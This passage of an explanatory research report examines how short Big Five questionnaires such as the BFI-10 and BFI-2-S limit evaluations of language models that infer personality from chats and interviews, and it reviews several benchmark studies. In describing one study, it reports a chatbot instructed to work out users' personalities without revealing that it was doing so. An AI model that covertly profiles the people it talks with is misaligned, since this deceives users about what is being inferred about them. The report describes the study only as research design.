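The number of possible scores grows by four with every item, since the sum of k answers can be anything from k to 5k. The questionnaire cannot reliably tell all of these scores apart. On the six-item scale, neighbouring scores are 0.17 points apart after averaging, but the error in one person's score has a standard deviation more than twice that size. Random error is the main limit on resolution for longer scales, while the gap between neighbouring scores matters mainly on the two-item scale, where it is half a point.

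With two items per trait, the questionnaire puts two randomly chosen people in the right order about 74% of the time. This rises to about 82% with six items and 87% with twelve, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures assume that scores and errors are normally distributed, and they ignore ties.

These figures treat all items as interchangeable, but two BFI-2 items about trust resemble each other more than either resembles an item about compassion. Suppose items from the same facet correlate .45 and items from different facets of the same trait correlate .25. On the twelve-item scale, each item shares a facet with three of the other eleven, and the average correlation is .30. On the BFI-2-S, each item shares a facet with one of the other five, and the average is .29. On the BFI-2-XS, no two items share a facet, so the average is .25. Alpha is then .84 for twelve items, .71 for six and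 .50 for three. Accounting for facets barely changes the six-item alpha, but the three-item alpha falls further than the table suggests because its items were chosen from different facets.

### Published figures for the three forms

The BFI-2's published reliabilities are close to those in the table. *Effect of MDMA-assisted therapy on mood and anxiety symptoms in advanced-stage cancer*, the protocol for a drug trial that uses the questionnaire, summarises Soto and John's results. For the traits, alphas were .83 to .85 and retest reliability was .76. For the facets, alphas ranged from .66 to .85 and retest reliabilities from .66 to .83. Halving the length of a trait scale with an alpha of .84 would lower its alpha to about .72.

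*A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* reports higher retest correlations among students who answered the BFI-2 twice, at .89 for extraversion and .85 for both agreeableness and conscientiousness. Their alphas for these traits were .89, .74 and .82. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts .80, .59 and .69 for scales half as long. Agreeableness is the weakest, as on the BFI-10, although its twelve items now include compassion and respect. So its weakness in short forms isn't only due to the two items Rammstedt and John chose.

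Retest reliability seems to fall more slowly than the formula predicts when a scale gets shorter. Students' retest reliability on the BFI-44 averaged .84, from which the formula predicts .54 for two items. The BFI-10 had .75, probably because people give stable answers to particular items, as the student who didn't care for art did. The BFI-2-S should therefore look nearly as stable as the BFI-2 on a retest. *Validation of the short and extra-short forms of the Big Five Inventory-2* (Rammstedt, Danner and colleagues, 2020) found high retest stability for the German versions of both short forms.

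Their study is also the best check on validity, since it compared the short forms with a separate questionnaire, the NEO-PI-R, in a large and varied German sample. Scores on both short forms agreed substantially with NEO-PI-R scores. The BFI-2-S facets correlated with the NEO-PI-R's facets in the same pattern as the full BFI-2's did, and they improved predictions of outcomes such as life satisfaction and intelligence over the five trait scores alone.

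A short form's correlation with the full questionnaire is much weaker evidence, because the shared items inflate it, as with the BFI-10. If the items in a twelve-item scale correlate .30 with each other on average, the total of six of them will correlate .93 with the full scale but only .72 with the total of the other six.

*The Norwegian Adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* has a related limitation. It tests both short forms on 409 people who had answered all 60 items, and the researchers picked out the relevant answers afterwards. They call the results tentative because people may answer differently when they see only 30 items. A five-factor model that also allowed for each person's tendency to agree fitted the BFI-2-S adequately, with a CFI (a common index of fit) of .902, just above the .90 that many researchers treat as the minimum.

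Alphas for the BFI-2-XS show how much reliability depends on who answers. In *Validation of the Turkish Fear of War Scale (FOWARS)*, the three-item scales had alphas between .71 and .78, far above the .50 to .56 expected from the calculations above. The same paper cites alphas of .63 to .78 for the full twelve-item scales in an earlier Turkish community sample. A quarter of the items can't measure a trait more consistently than the full set does in the same people, so the difference must come from the samples. An evaluation that uses a questionnaire as ground truth should therefore report the questionnaire's reliability among its own participants.

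### Does the longer short form earn its extra items?

One comparison suggests that the extra items may not matter much. *Short Forms Do Not Fall Short* compares the BFI-10, the BFI-2-XS and the BFI-2-S in a sample representative of adults in Germany, looking at reliabilities, factor loadings, model fit, comparability across age, gender and education, and correlations with outside criteria. The researchers concluded that all three forms measure the traits adequately, with coefficients of mostly comparable size.

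This conflicts with the table less than it seems to. Correlations between personality and outside criteria are usually small, so measurement error lowers them only slightly in absolute terms. By the table's figures, a correlation of .25 measured with the BFI-2-S would be .20 with the BFI-10, a difference that is easy to miss when comparing many coefficients. The researchers were also interested in the traits as latent variables, which are statistical estimates of what the items share, with each item's error removed. Survey researchers can use latent variables, but someone who checks a language model's estimate against one person's score is using the raw average, which still contains all the error.

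On Colby College's page *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, Soto and John themselves recommend using all 60 items for most studies because the full measure is more reliable and valid. They reserve the BFI-2-S and BFI-2-XS for studies where time or fatigue rules out the full version.

### Facet scores are two-item scores again

The BFI-2-S gives 15 facet scores as well as the five trait scores. Each facet score is the average of two answers, so it has the same nine possible values as a BFI-10 trait score. The two items for a facet are more alike than the two for a BFI-10 trait, which raises alpha. Two items that correlate .45 have an alpha of .62, compared with .46 for two that correlate .30.

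The next table shows how uneven the result would be. The first two columns of figures come from the Japanese students, who answered four items per facet. The third is the Spearman-Brown prediction for two items per facet.

| Facet | Alpha, four items | Retest, four items | Predicted alpha, two items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability | .86 | .85 | .75 |
| Assertiveness | .74 | .84 | .59 |
| Energy level | .73 | .78 | .57 |
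| Compassion | .59 | .72 | .42 |
| Respectfulness | .51 | .72 | .34 |
| Trust | .58 | .78 | .41 |

The actual values for a short form could be higher, because Soto and John could keep the better items. But a sociability score would probably be usable for one person, while a respectfulness score probably would not.

Comparisons between facets are harder still. The main reason to want facet scores is to say something like "she is compassionate but not trusting", and that is a statement about the difference between two scores. Facets of the same trait overlap, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what they reliably measure and keeps the error of both. The formula for two scores with equal spread is:

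reliability of the difference = (average reliability − correlation between the scores) / (1 − correlation between the scores)

For the BFI-2, facet alphas were around .75 and facets of the same trait correlated about .54, so the difference between two such facets has a reliability of .46. In the BFI-2-S, which has two items per facet, the alpha falls to .60 and the correlation to about .43, and the reliability of the difference is only .30. Most of the variation in people's facet profiles is then noise, so the BFI-2-S could hardly confirm or refute a language model's inference from an interview that someone is kind but suspicious.

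Facet scores are safer for findings about groups, but the groups have to be large. If a model's estimates correlated .30 with people's true levels of trust, they would correlate only .23 with a two-item trust score whose reliability is .60. In a sample of 100 people, the standard error of that correlation is about .10, so the observed correlation could easily be near zero.

### Language models against a sixty-item questionnaire

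No published study seems to have used the BFI-2-S, or any other thirty-item form, as ground truth for evaluating language models. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), which reviews earlier attempts to infer the Big Five with language models, mentions the BFI-2-S as one of the shorter versions available, but a Czech experiment it describes used the BFI-44.

The closest study used the BFI-2, the parent of the BFI-2-S. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 American adults chat with GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. Each person sent 15 messages, then filled in the questionnaire. The researchers then gave GPT-4 each transcript three times, asked for Big Five scores each time, and averaged them.

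The researchers randomly assigned participants, who didn't know what the study was about, to one of three chatbots. One had instructions to work out the user's personality without revealing that it was doing so, another to get to know the user as if meeting for the first time, and the third simply to be a helpful assistant. The researchers told half the participants to have a natural conversation and the other half to use the chatbot however they liked, which made no significant difference to accuracy.

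| Chatbot's instructions | Average r with the BFI-2 | Range over traits and user instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the user's personality | .44 | .25 to .64 |
| Get to know the user | .22 | .07 to .37 |
| Be a helpful assistant | .12 | .00 to .21 |

All three rows used the same questionnaire and the same scoring model, but the conversations differed in how much they revealed about the person. A weak correlation can therefore come from uninformative text even when the questionnaire used as ground truth is long and reliable.

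The questionnaire's length would have mattered much less. Going by the reliabilities in the earlier table, the best chatbot's .44 would have been about .41 with a six-item scale and .33 with a two-item one, and the worst chatbot's .12 would have been about .11 and .09. So a two-item ground truth would have lowered the best result by about a quarter, but the best chatbot would still have been obviously ahead of the worst.

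Two features of the design make the correlation of .44 harder to interpret. The assessing chatbot asked people about themselves, so GPT-4 was partly using one self-description to predict another that the same person gave a few minutes later. Friends and colleagues, whose ratings agree with self-reports about as well, judge from behaviour too. The groups were also small, with about 94 people for each combination of chatbot and user instructions. A correlation of .44 in a group that size has a 95% confidence interval from about .26 to .59, so the ranking of individual traits within a group is uncertain. More participants would narrow that interval much more than a longer questionnaire would.

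Peters and colleagues also found that GPT-4 tended to score people lower than they scored themselves on all five traits. This does not affect the correlations but would increase the mean absolute error, however reliable the questionnaire was.

The median participant in the study finished everything, including the chat, a short survey about it, the 60 items and some demographic questions, in 19 minutes and 17 seconds. Using the BFI-2-S instead would have saved each participant about five minutes. That is a lot of time in a national survey with dozens of topics, but in an evaluation that already includes a long conversation, having twice as many items per trait is worth the extra five minutes.

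## What shorter questionnaires did to findings in psychology and politics

Researchers debated very short personality scales long before anyone used them to evaluate language models. Their studies compare how short and long scales relate to outcomes such as grades and political opinions, which gives a sense of what a short scale distorts and what it leaves intact.

### A weak measure flatters its rivals

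Credé, Harms and colleagues (2012), in *An evaluation of the consequences of using short measures*, compared how well Big Five scales with one, two or more items per trait explained the behaviour of 437 employees and 355 college students. The shortest scales, especially those with one item per trait, made personality look substantially less important than the longer ones did. A researcher who used such short scales could easily miss a real effect (a false negative).

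Credé and colleagues also warned of false positives. To test whether a new scale improves on predictions of job performance from existing measures, psychologists usually put it in a regression with conscientiousness, which estimates the effect of each while holding the other constant. If the conscientiousness score is noisy, the regression removes only part of the effect of conscientiousness. The new scale can pick up the rest, even if it contributes nothing of its own.

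The example below shows the size of the problem. In it, true conscientiousness correlates .40 with performance and .60 with the new scale, which has no effect of its own. Items on the conscientiousness scale correlate .30 with each other. The last column is the chance that a study of 437 people finds a statistically significant effect for the new scale, which should be 5%.

| Conscientiousness items | Reliability | Performance variance that conscientiousness explains | Apparent effect of the new scale | Chance of a false positive |
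|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .30 | 4.8% | .19 | 97% |
| 2 | .46 | 7.4% | .16 | 87% |
| 6 | .72 | 11.5% | .09 | 41% |
| 12 | .84 | 13.4% | .06 | 18% |

With a perfect measure, conscientiousness would explain 16% of the variance and the new scale would have no effect. With the two-item scale, conscientiousness explains less than half as much, and a study would nearly always find a false effect of the new scale. Even twelve items don't fully solve the problem. A larger sample makes the problem worse, because the false effect stays the same size and becomes easier to detect.

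The new scale in this example could be a language model's personality estimate. If it still predicts job performance after researchers control for BFI-10 scores, it may capture something the questionnaire missed, or it may just be a second measure of the same trait.

### Two items or eighteen

Bakker and Lelkes (2018) asked in *Selling Ourselves Short?* whether short scales had misled political scientists. They began with need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking, which isn't one of the Big Five. The full scale has 18 items, but most political surveys use only two.

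In their first experiment, 883 Americans read a short article about a proposal to ban food irradiation. Some versions said that one party supported the ban and the other opposed it, and a control version mentioned neither party. The experiment tested whether people who enjoy thinking follow their own party more or less than others do. The two-item scale gave an effect of 0.07 with a standard error of 0.08, so it detected no difference. The 18-item scale gave 0.26 with a standard error of 0.13, which suggests that people who enjoy thinking follow their party more. That result is only just significant, so it isn't strong evidence by itself.

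The second, larger experiment used data on 4,544 Dutch adults who watched a campaign video with either a centre-right or a radical-right message on immigration. People who scored higher on need for cognition responded less favourably to the radical message, relative to the moderate one. This effect shrank from −0.17 with all 18 items of the scale to −0.12 with six and −0.08 with two.

Bakker and Lelkes then calculated the effect for all 262,143 possible subsets of the 18 items, to check that the standard two items weren't just an unlucky choice. The table shows the typical effect for subsets of a given size, as a share of the effect with all 18 items. The last column shows the share expected if random error were the only problem and the items correlated .30 with each other.

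| Items | Share of the 18-item effect | Share predicted from random error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about a third (second experiment) | .34 |
| 2 | about .40 (first experiment) | .52 |
| 4 | about .75 (both) | .71 |
| 9 | about .90 (both) | .90 |

The match is close, so most of the loss seems to come from ordinary measurement error. The standard two items did worse than about 70% of the other possible pairs, but even an average pair lost about half the effect or more.

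The "more than twice as large" difference would be smaller if measured with correlations. Bakker and Lelkes put every scale on a range from 0 to 1 and reported the effect of moving from one end to the other. Random error shrinks such an effect in proportion to the reliability, but shrinks a correlation only in proportion to the square root of the reliability. An effect that doubles in their results would therefore grow to only about 1.4 times its size if expressed as a correlation. The second experiment fits this, since the effect was about 2 standard errors from zero with two items and about 2.8 with 18.

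### The Big Five and political ideology

For the Big Five, Bakker and Lelkes compared the BFI-10, which has two items per trait, with a 50-item questionnaire that has ten. The longer questionnaire came from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection of personality items. Among 1,419 Dutch adults who completed both and answered questions about politics, associations with ideology were about twice as strong with the 50-item form. Going from two items to ten should multiply effects on this scale by about 1.8, so the BFI-10's brevity could explain most of the difference.

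The stronger associations changed some conclusions. Conscientiousness had no clear relation to economic conservatism when measured with the BFI-10, but more conscientious people were more conservative when it was measured with the 50-item form. Agreeable people were less economically conservative on both forms, but the association was roughly three times as large on the longer one. The choice of form made no real difference for neuroticism. The BFI-10 had an advantage in timing, since people answered it in the same survey as the political questions and had completed the IPIP items months earlier.

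Bakker and Lelkes distinguish errors in the size of an effect from errors in its sign, and they use extraversion as their example of a sign error. People who scored as more extraverted on the 50-item form were more economically conservative, but the BFI-10 gave a slightly negative association. That estimate wasn't distinguishable from zero, so it's weak evidence that a short scale can reverse a real relationship.

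In principle, a short scale can understate or exaggerate an effect because it covers only part of the trait. The BFI-10's agreeableness items are about trusting people and finding fault with them. Compared with a broad agreeableness score, that score would probably correlate more strongly with trust in politicians and less strongly with volunteering at a hospice. Bakker and Lelkes cite an example from 2011 in which ideology was more closely related to neuroticism, agreeableness and extraversion on the ten-item TIPI than on the BFI-44.

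The researchers had no independent criterion, such as observed behaviour, so they couldn't prove that the longer form's results were closer to the truth. The two questionnaires also differ in more than length, so to isolate its effect they tried every subset of the ten IPIP items for each trait. The two-item subsets did about as badly as the BFI-10. They advise against using the BFI-10 in this kind of research and suggest six to eight items per trait.

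### The case for short scales

Beatrice Rammstedt, who co-developed the BFI-10, and Constanze Beierlein defend short questionnaires in *Can't we make it any shorter?* (2014). They argue, as the 2013 validation of the BFI-10 did, that alpha is a poor measure for scales whose items are meant to differ. The critics' results partly support this argument. Bakker and Lelkes found that, among need-for-cognition scales of the same length, neither a higher alpha nor choosing the items with the highest factor loadings brought the results closer to those of the full scale.

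Another argument for short questionnaires is that long ones tire people. Bored respondents may skip questions, answer carelessly or give up, so the extra items can add errors. The calculations that favour long scales assume that people answer the sixtieth item as carefully as the first.

They also argue that short scales suit comparisons between groups, which may be the strongest part of their defence. Suppose a survey is meant to estimate the average extraversion of a population. With items like those in the earlier table, about 1,800 people answering two items each give the same precision as 1,000 people answering twelve, with 3,600 answers instead of 12,000. If the survey already reaches thousands of people for other reasons, asking each of them ten more questions would be a poor use of survey time.

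The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack tested this kind of use on his blog. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, uses a 15-item form called the BFI-S, with three items per trait. The panel hadn't shown the rise in conscientiousness with age that other researchers had reported, and a critic blamed the short form. Schimmack took an existing dataset of people who had answered all 44 BFI items and scored the 15 items separately. For each trait, the table shows the gap between women and men in standard deviations and the correlation with age.

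| Trait | Gender gap, BFI-44 | Gender gap, BFI-S | Correlation with age, BFI-44 | Correlation with age, BFI-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | .45 | .48 | −.08 | −.08 |
| Extraversion | .14 | .21 | −.01 | −.04 |
| Openness | −.10 | −.03 | .08 | −.02 |
| Agreeableness | .20 | .18 | .09 | .08 |
| Conscientiousness | .14 | .12 | .26 | .25 |

The two forms give nearly the same results except on openness. Three items were enough to detect the relationship between age and conscientiousness, so the short form probably wasn't why the panel had missed it. Schimmack attributes part of the difference on openness to items about art, which have their own relationship with age.

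He also found a weakness of long scales. He estimated how much each score reflects a general tendency to describe oneself favourably. Ignoring the sign, this tendency correlated between .36 and .44 with the BFI-44 scores, and between .29 and .33 with the BFI-S scores, except for BFI-S conscientiousness, at .44. Adding items reduces random error, but not a bias that affects all of them. At .44, nearly a fifth of the variation in a score comes from people describing themselves too favourably or too unfavourably, and a language model that judged the person accurately wouldn't reproduce it.

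Schimmack also compared both forms with statistical estimates of the traits based on all 44 items. For extraversion, the correlations were .83 for the full scale and .82 for the short one, and for openness they were .76 and .66. These correlations somewhat overstate the short form's quality because its own items helped to produce the estimates. Hahn, Gottschling and Spinath (*Short measurements of personality*, 2012) compared the BFI-S with a separate questionnaire, the NEO-PI-R, in 598 German adults and found the BFI-S generally acceptable, with shortcomings for agreeableness.

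Sleep, Lynam and Miller (2021), in *A Comparison of the Validity of Very Brief Measures*, were less favourable to short forms. They gave several very short Big Five forms and some longer ones to 494 people online. Most of the short forms agreed adequately with the longer ones, but the longer ones captured considerably more information. They recommend using a longer measure whenever possible.

### When ten items did as well as forty-four

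Surprising evidence for the BFI-10 comes from Thalmayer, Saucier and Eigenhuis (2011), in *Comparative Validity of Brief to Medium-Length Big Five and Big Six Personality Questionnaires*. They gave several questionnaires to 227 students at the University of Oregon and collected outcomes that didn't depend on self-report, including grades, complaints on the students' conduct records, punctuality for the study appointment and number of Facebook contacts. For each questionnaire, they calculated a multiple correlation, R, which measures how well the best weighted combination of its trait scores predicts the outcome after accounting for age and gender.

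For overall grades, R was .35 with the BFI-10 and .25 with the BFI-44. For grades in the terms after the study, it was .30 and .24. Across all eleven outcomes, the BFI-10 did better on eight (mostly by .04 or less), equally well on one and worse on two. The 50-item IPIP questionnaire, which had done much better than the BFI-10 in the Dutch political data, came last in a ranking of 13 questionnaires, and its 20-item version did at least as well.

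The ten items probably did well because Rammstedt and John chose them well. Thalmayer and colleagues made three other ten-item forms by drawing at random from the rest of the BFI-44, and these forms had an average R of only .19 for overall grades. That is close to the .15 or so that five scores unrelated to grades would average by chance with about 200 students, since a multiple correlation can't be negative.

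The result seems to contradict the rule that longer scales predict better, but the rule assumes that the added items are as good as the first ones. If k items have an average correlation of r̄ with each other, the correlation between their total and an outcome is:

(sum of the items' correlations with the outcome) / √(k + k(k − 1)·r̄)

If two items correlate .30 with each other and .20 each with grades, their combined score correlates .25 with grades. Adding six equally good items raises that correlation to .32. If the six new items correlate only .05 with grades, the combined correlation falls to .14, although the scale is much more reliable. In this example, the new items have to correlate at least .14 with grades to improve on the original two.

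Thalmayer and colleagues think something like this happened with the BFI. They conclude that the BFI-10 seems to predict at least as well as the BFI-44, but warn that the result may not hold for other outcomes or populations. The sample was also too small to settle the matter, as no difference between the two forms reached the size they had set as substantial. The researchers took the ten BFI-10 answers from the 44-item form, which students completed during an hour in which they answered about 400 items, so the short form could not benefit from less tired respondents.

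The result is limited evidence about ground truth. The trait that predicted grades was conscientiousness, which the BFI-10 measures with two items about work, one on being thorough and one on being lazy. Such items could predict grades well and still measure imprecisely how organised or dependable a particular student is.

### Comparing groups and describing one person

Researchers disagree much more about whether short scales are good enough for studying groups than about whether they are good enough for assessing individuals. Rammstedt and Beierlein defend short scales for group research, while psychologists who study test length warn against relying on them for decisions about one person. *Shortening the S-STAI* assesses the two uses separately for twelve shortened versions of a 20-item anxiety questionnaire.

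Errors cancel out in an average over many people, but testing more people doesn't make any one person's score more precise. With two items like those in the earlier table, a score of 3.5 has a 95% margin of error of about 1.3 points either way, which covers most of the scale from 1 to 5. With twelve items, the margin is still about half a point.

*On the consistency of individual classification using short scales* (Emons, Sijtsma and Meijer, 2007) found that tests of up to 15 items, when used to decide which patients need treatment, could classify at most half of a group consistently. Tests of 20 or 40 items did much better. Measuring change is harder, because both the first and the second score contain error. The simulations in *Assessing individual change using short tests and questionnaires* (Kruyen, Emons and Sijtsma, 2014) showed that shorter tests raised the risk of wrong conclusions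 about whether a client had changed.

A person's rank in a group is also easier to measure than their level on the scale. *Does the Length of a Questionnaire Matter?* (2014) applies generalizability theory, which splits error into its sources, to long and short Big Five scales. One source is that some items are easier to agree with than others. German adults gave "does a thorough job" an average of 4.30, and a different item about conscientiousness might have averaged 3.6. Using that item instead would lower everyone's score without changing their order. The lower scores would matter for deciding whether someone is highly conscientious (an absolute decision), but not for deciding which of two people is more conscientious (a relative decision).

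Differences between items' average answers make a scale less reliable for measuring people's levels than for ranking people. This affects short scales more because they have fewer items to average over. Suppose the average answers to different items have a standard deviation of 0.45 points. A two-item scale with a reliability of .46 for ranking people then has a reliability of .41 for measuring their levels. With six items, the reliability is .72 for ranking and .67 for levels.

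### Where evaluating a language model fits

Researchers who compare a model's estimate with each person's score are using the questionnaire to describe individuals. Mean absolute error counts every gap between the two as the model's error, and kappa does the same with every mismatch between categories. Even if a model estimated everyone's true score exactly, its estimates would differ from their two-item scores by about 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.21 points for twelve-item scores. Recruiting more people would make those averages more precise but wouldn't reduce them. If the model gives one score for the whole trait, differences between items add to the error, because the model has no information about whether the questionnaire used items most people agree with. These differences matter less if the model rates the same ten items.

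A correlation across hundreds of people is closer to group research. It depends on the order and spacing of people's scores, so it isn't affected by how easy the items are to agree with. Chance differences between samples also shrink as the number of people grows. For a correlation of .30, the standard error is about .09 with 100 people and .04 with 500.

Random error in a questionnaire doesn't bias a group average, but it weakens a correlation however many people take part. Researchers can correct for this, so the correlation can still support a claim about how well a model ranks people in general. No correction can recover a particular person's true score, though, so a two-item score can't show that the model misjudged that person.

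## A benchmark of 555 interviews scored against the BFI-10

Zhu and colleagues used 555 interviews to compare language models' personality estimates with BFI-10 self-reports. Without extra training, the most accurate model's estimates correlated .25 with self-reports on conscientiousness, .13 on agreeableness and almost zero on the other three traits.

In July 2025, the group released a preprint that tested three models. A September preprint, *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, added models that the researchers had trained on some of the interviews. The July work appeared in a journal in December, with a fourth model added, as *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The September work became a journal article in October 2026, *Personality Inference From Semistructured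 Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), which reported far better results for the trained models.

### The people and their interviews

The interviews come from five earlier studies of how people adjust to stress. The participants were 254 people recruited after an injury or traumatic event, 103 firefighters, 84 first-year college students, 61 people with multiple sclerosis and 53 other adults. They were 18 to 89 years old, with an average age of 39, and about half were women. The analyses cover the 518 who had complete BFI-10 answers.

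The December article's supplement, *Supplementary Analyses and Materials for Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), contains the five interview questions. Interviewers first asked people to list everything they had done the day before. They next asked what it was like to deal with a particular difficulty, such as a dangerous job or a chronic illness, and how the person was coping. The last two questions were about a bad event and a good event from roughly the past two weeks. People could talk for up to three minutes per question. Zhu and colleagues explain in the October 2026 article that some of the five studies used only three or four questions and adapted them to their participants. The transcripts average 2,955 words and range from 387 to 7,143.

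None of the interview questions is about imagination, art, tidiness or trust, so a model can judge these only if the person happens to mention something relevant. In *Comment on Zhu J, Li X, Maharjan J, Coifman KG, Jin R*, Liu (2026) objects that the researchers never tested whether human readers could infer personality from these transcripts. Without that comparison, a weak result could mean that the models are poor judges or that the interviews reveal too little. Even ratings by friends and partners correlated with BFI-10 self-reports at only about .44 in Rammstedt and John's samples.

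### The pilot and its scoring error

The group had already tried the idea in January 2025. *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 102 people, probably the firefighters, since 96 of them were men. The models' trait scores had correlations between −.09 and .19 with the BFI-10.

The researchers nevertheless concluded that the models were more accurate when they rated the ten BFI-10 items first. They based this mainly on the mean difference, the gap between the group's average self-report and the model's average estimate. That gap can be zero even if the model is wrong about every individual. For "is relaxed, handles stress well", they reported "perfect alignment" between GPT-4o mini and the participants with depressive symptoms because the two averages were equal. Across all 102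 people, the model's ratings of that item had a correlation of −.22 with the self-reports.

The extraversion results also contain a scoring error. For the other four traits, the reported differences exactly match those calculated from the two items. For extraversion, the item differences give −0.17 for GPT-4o and −0.57 for GPT-4o mini, but the researchers reported 0.60 and 0.25. Both wrong values can be reproduced exactly if the researchers reversed the participants' answers to "is reserved" but not the models', and the participants' average answer was 3.29. The error doesn't affect the trait scores in the later papers because the models gave those scores directly.

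### What the models read

The December article tested four models. GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini are small, cheap versions of OpenAI's models. Meta's Llama 3.3 and a DeepSeek model based on it are mid-sized, with 70 billion parameters each.

Zhu and colleagues first cleaned the transcripts by converting the text to lower case, deleting punctuation, shortening repeated words and fillers, and removing common words with NLTK, a text-processing library. This may have removed important information. NLTK's standard list of common English words includes "I", "no" and "not", so "I was not nervous at all" would become "nervous". Such cleaning suits older programs that count words, but language models rely on grammar and word order. Liu also criticises the removal of punctuation, which can signal sentence structure and emotion.

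However, the models may not have read the cleaned text. In the one full GPT-5 Mini answer included in the supplement, the model comments on the speaker's "umm"s and self-corrections and quotes a phrase containing "the" and "we", words the cleaning would have removed. In the October 2026 article, the researchers gave GPT-5 Mini the transcripts as conversations, including the interviewer's questions. It did no better, and its highest correlation was .16, so the cleaning probably doesn't explain the weak results.

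The instructions may have mattered more. The prompt for the ten items told the model to score only what the person had "actually expressed" and defined 3 as "neutral or unclear", whereas 3 on the BFI-10 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing. About 400 of the 518 people rated their imagination as 4 or 5, but GPT-4.1 Mini gave fewer than 100 people a rating that high. The model may have been following its instructions, since someone who describes a shift at work and a visit to the gym has not expressed any imagination.

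### Results for single items

The supplement gives the results for each item and model. The next table shows the range across the four models.

| Item | Correlation with self-report | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Is reserved | −.13 to .05 | 1.14 to 2.10 |
| Is generally trusting | .05 to .15 | 1.18 to 1.37 |
| Tends to be lazy | .00 to .27 | 1.87 to 2.55 |
| Is relaxed, handles stress well | −.10 to .04 | 1.45 to 1.69 |
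| Has few artistic interests | −.18 to −.01 | 1.19 to 1.57 |
| Is outgoing, sociable | −.06 to −.02 | 1.18 to 1.68 |
| Tends to find fault with others | −.06 to .17 | 1.21 to 2.00 |
| Does a thorough job | .02 to .15 | 1.20 to 1.63 |
| Gets nervous easily | −.12 to .04 | 1.18 to 1.66 |
| Has an active imagination | .00 to .15 | 1.47 to 1.53 |

The highest correlation was GPT-4.1 Mini's .27 for laziness, perhaps because people say outright that they put things off. The laziness item also had the largest errors in the table. GPT-5 Mini's mean absolute error on it was 2.55, whereas answering 3 for everyone would give an error of at most 2, since the scale runs from 1 to 5.

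With 518 people, a correlation above about .09 or below about −.09 is statistically significant. Of the 40 correlations, 11 were significantly positive and six significantly negative. Random error in the BFI-10 can't explain the negative ones, because it weakens correlations but doesn't reverse them. Differences between the five groups might explain them. For example, firefighters may have the most frightening stories but consider themselves calm. A model that takes the stories as signs of nervousness would then rank the groups in reverse order.

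### Results for the five traits

The next table shows how well the models did when they scored the five traits directly. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives more weight to large errors. The last column is calculated from the means and standard deviations in the October 2026 article, which covers the same 518 people.

| Trait | r, GPT-4.1 Mini | r, range over four models | MAE, GPT-4.1 Mini | RMSE, GPT-4.1 Mini | RMSE of answering 3 for everyone |
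|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .25 | .15 to .25 | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.33 |
| Agreeableness | .13 | −.04 to .16 | 1.47 | 1.71 | 1.19 |
| Neuroticism | .07 | −.10 to .07 | 1.16 | 1.44 | 1.23 |
| Extraversion | .04 | −.11 to .04 | 0.94 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Openness | .02 | .00 to .02 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Answering 3 for everyone would have given a lower RMSE than GPT-4.1 Mini's predictions on all five traits. The model's openness predictions have the smallest error but almost no correlation with the BFI-10 scores, because most people score near the middle.

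Much of the error on agreeableness and conscientiousness comes from the models rating people too highly. Only about 100 people scored in the high range on these traits, but the models put nearly 300 more there. Zhu and colleagues think that training models to follow instructions makes them describe people as friendly and articulate by default.

The researchers also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. With this prompting, GPT-4.1 Mini's correlation for conscientiousness was .24, almost the same as before. Llama's fell from .22 to −.02, as the model rated more people near the middle.

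### Agreement on low, moderate and high

When the researchers sorted the trait scores into low, moderate and high, the model's category matched the self-report for 23% to 49% of people. Cohen's kappa ranged from −.07 to .11.

The paper also reports a more lenient measure, the share of people for whom the model was at most one category off. With chain-of-thought prompting, Llama reached 100% on three traits, but a model that calls everyone moderate would also score 100%, because "moderate" is next to both other categories.

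The categories don't fit the BFI-10 well. Zhu and colleagues describe sorting self-reports of 1 to 2 as low, 3 as moderate and 4 to 5 as high. With two items per trait, many people score exactly 2.5 or 3.5, which the rule doesn't assign to any category. The models' scores had no such gaps, since anything from 2.5 to 3.49 counted as moderate. Several agreement rates also rose between the July preprint and the December article, although the correlations stayed the same, so the researchers may have changed how they sorted the scores.

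### Repeated runs, other models and shorter texts

To test whether a model's scores are stable, the researchers ran GPT-4.1 Mini three times on 50 of the interviews, shuffling the order of the text segments. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people rather than between runs. The ICC was .81 to 1.00 for the traits and mostly .86 to .93 for the individual items, but only .61 for "has few artistic interests".

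According to Zhu and colleagues' July preprint, which has the same figures, this version of the ICC measures the reliability of the average of three runs. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an ICC of .61 for three runs corresponds to only .34 for one. The trait scores are still fairly stable, with single-run ICCs of .59 or more.

The models also agreed with each other much more than with the participants. The ICC between GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama and DeepSeek was .54 to .76 for the traits. On conscientiousness it was .74, while no model correlated above .25 with the self-reports. So the models responded to the same things in the interviews, but these were only weakly related to how people described themselves. Liu suspects that the models share assumptions about what a typical person is like. Agreement fell to .11 to .34 with chain-of-thought prompting, and to .02 to .26 on single items.

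In a test of text length, GPT-4.1 Mini read the first 100 words of each interview, the first 1,000 or the whole transcript. The correlations were mostly below .06 with 100 words, probably because people had only described their morning by that point. They were highest with 1,000 words, at .22 for agreeableness and .21 for conscientiousness. However, the same model had reached .25 for conscientiousness with whole transcripts in the main test, which is inconsistent with this result. The differences are small enough that chance or a change in the prompt could account for them.

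### Training models on the interviews

The September preprint also tested models trained on the interviews paired with their BFI-10 scores. One method was fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on examples with known answers. Another fitted a regression to predict the trait scores from embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text. The highest correlation was .255, for openness, and correlations for the embeddings alone were below .12.

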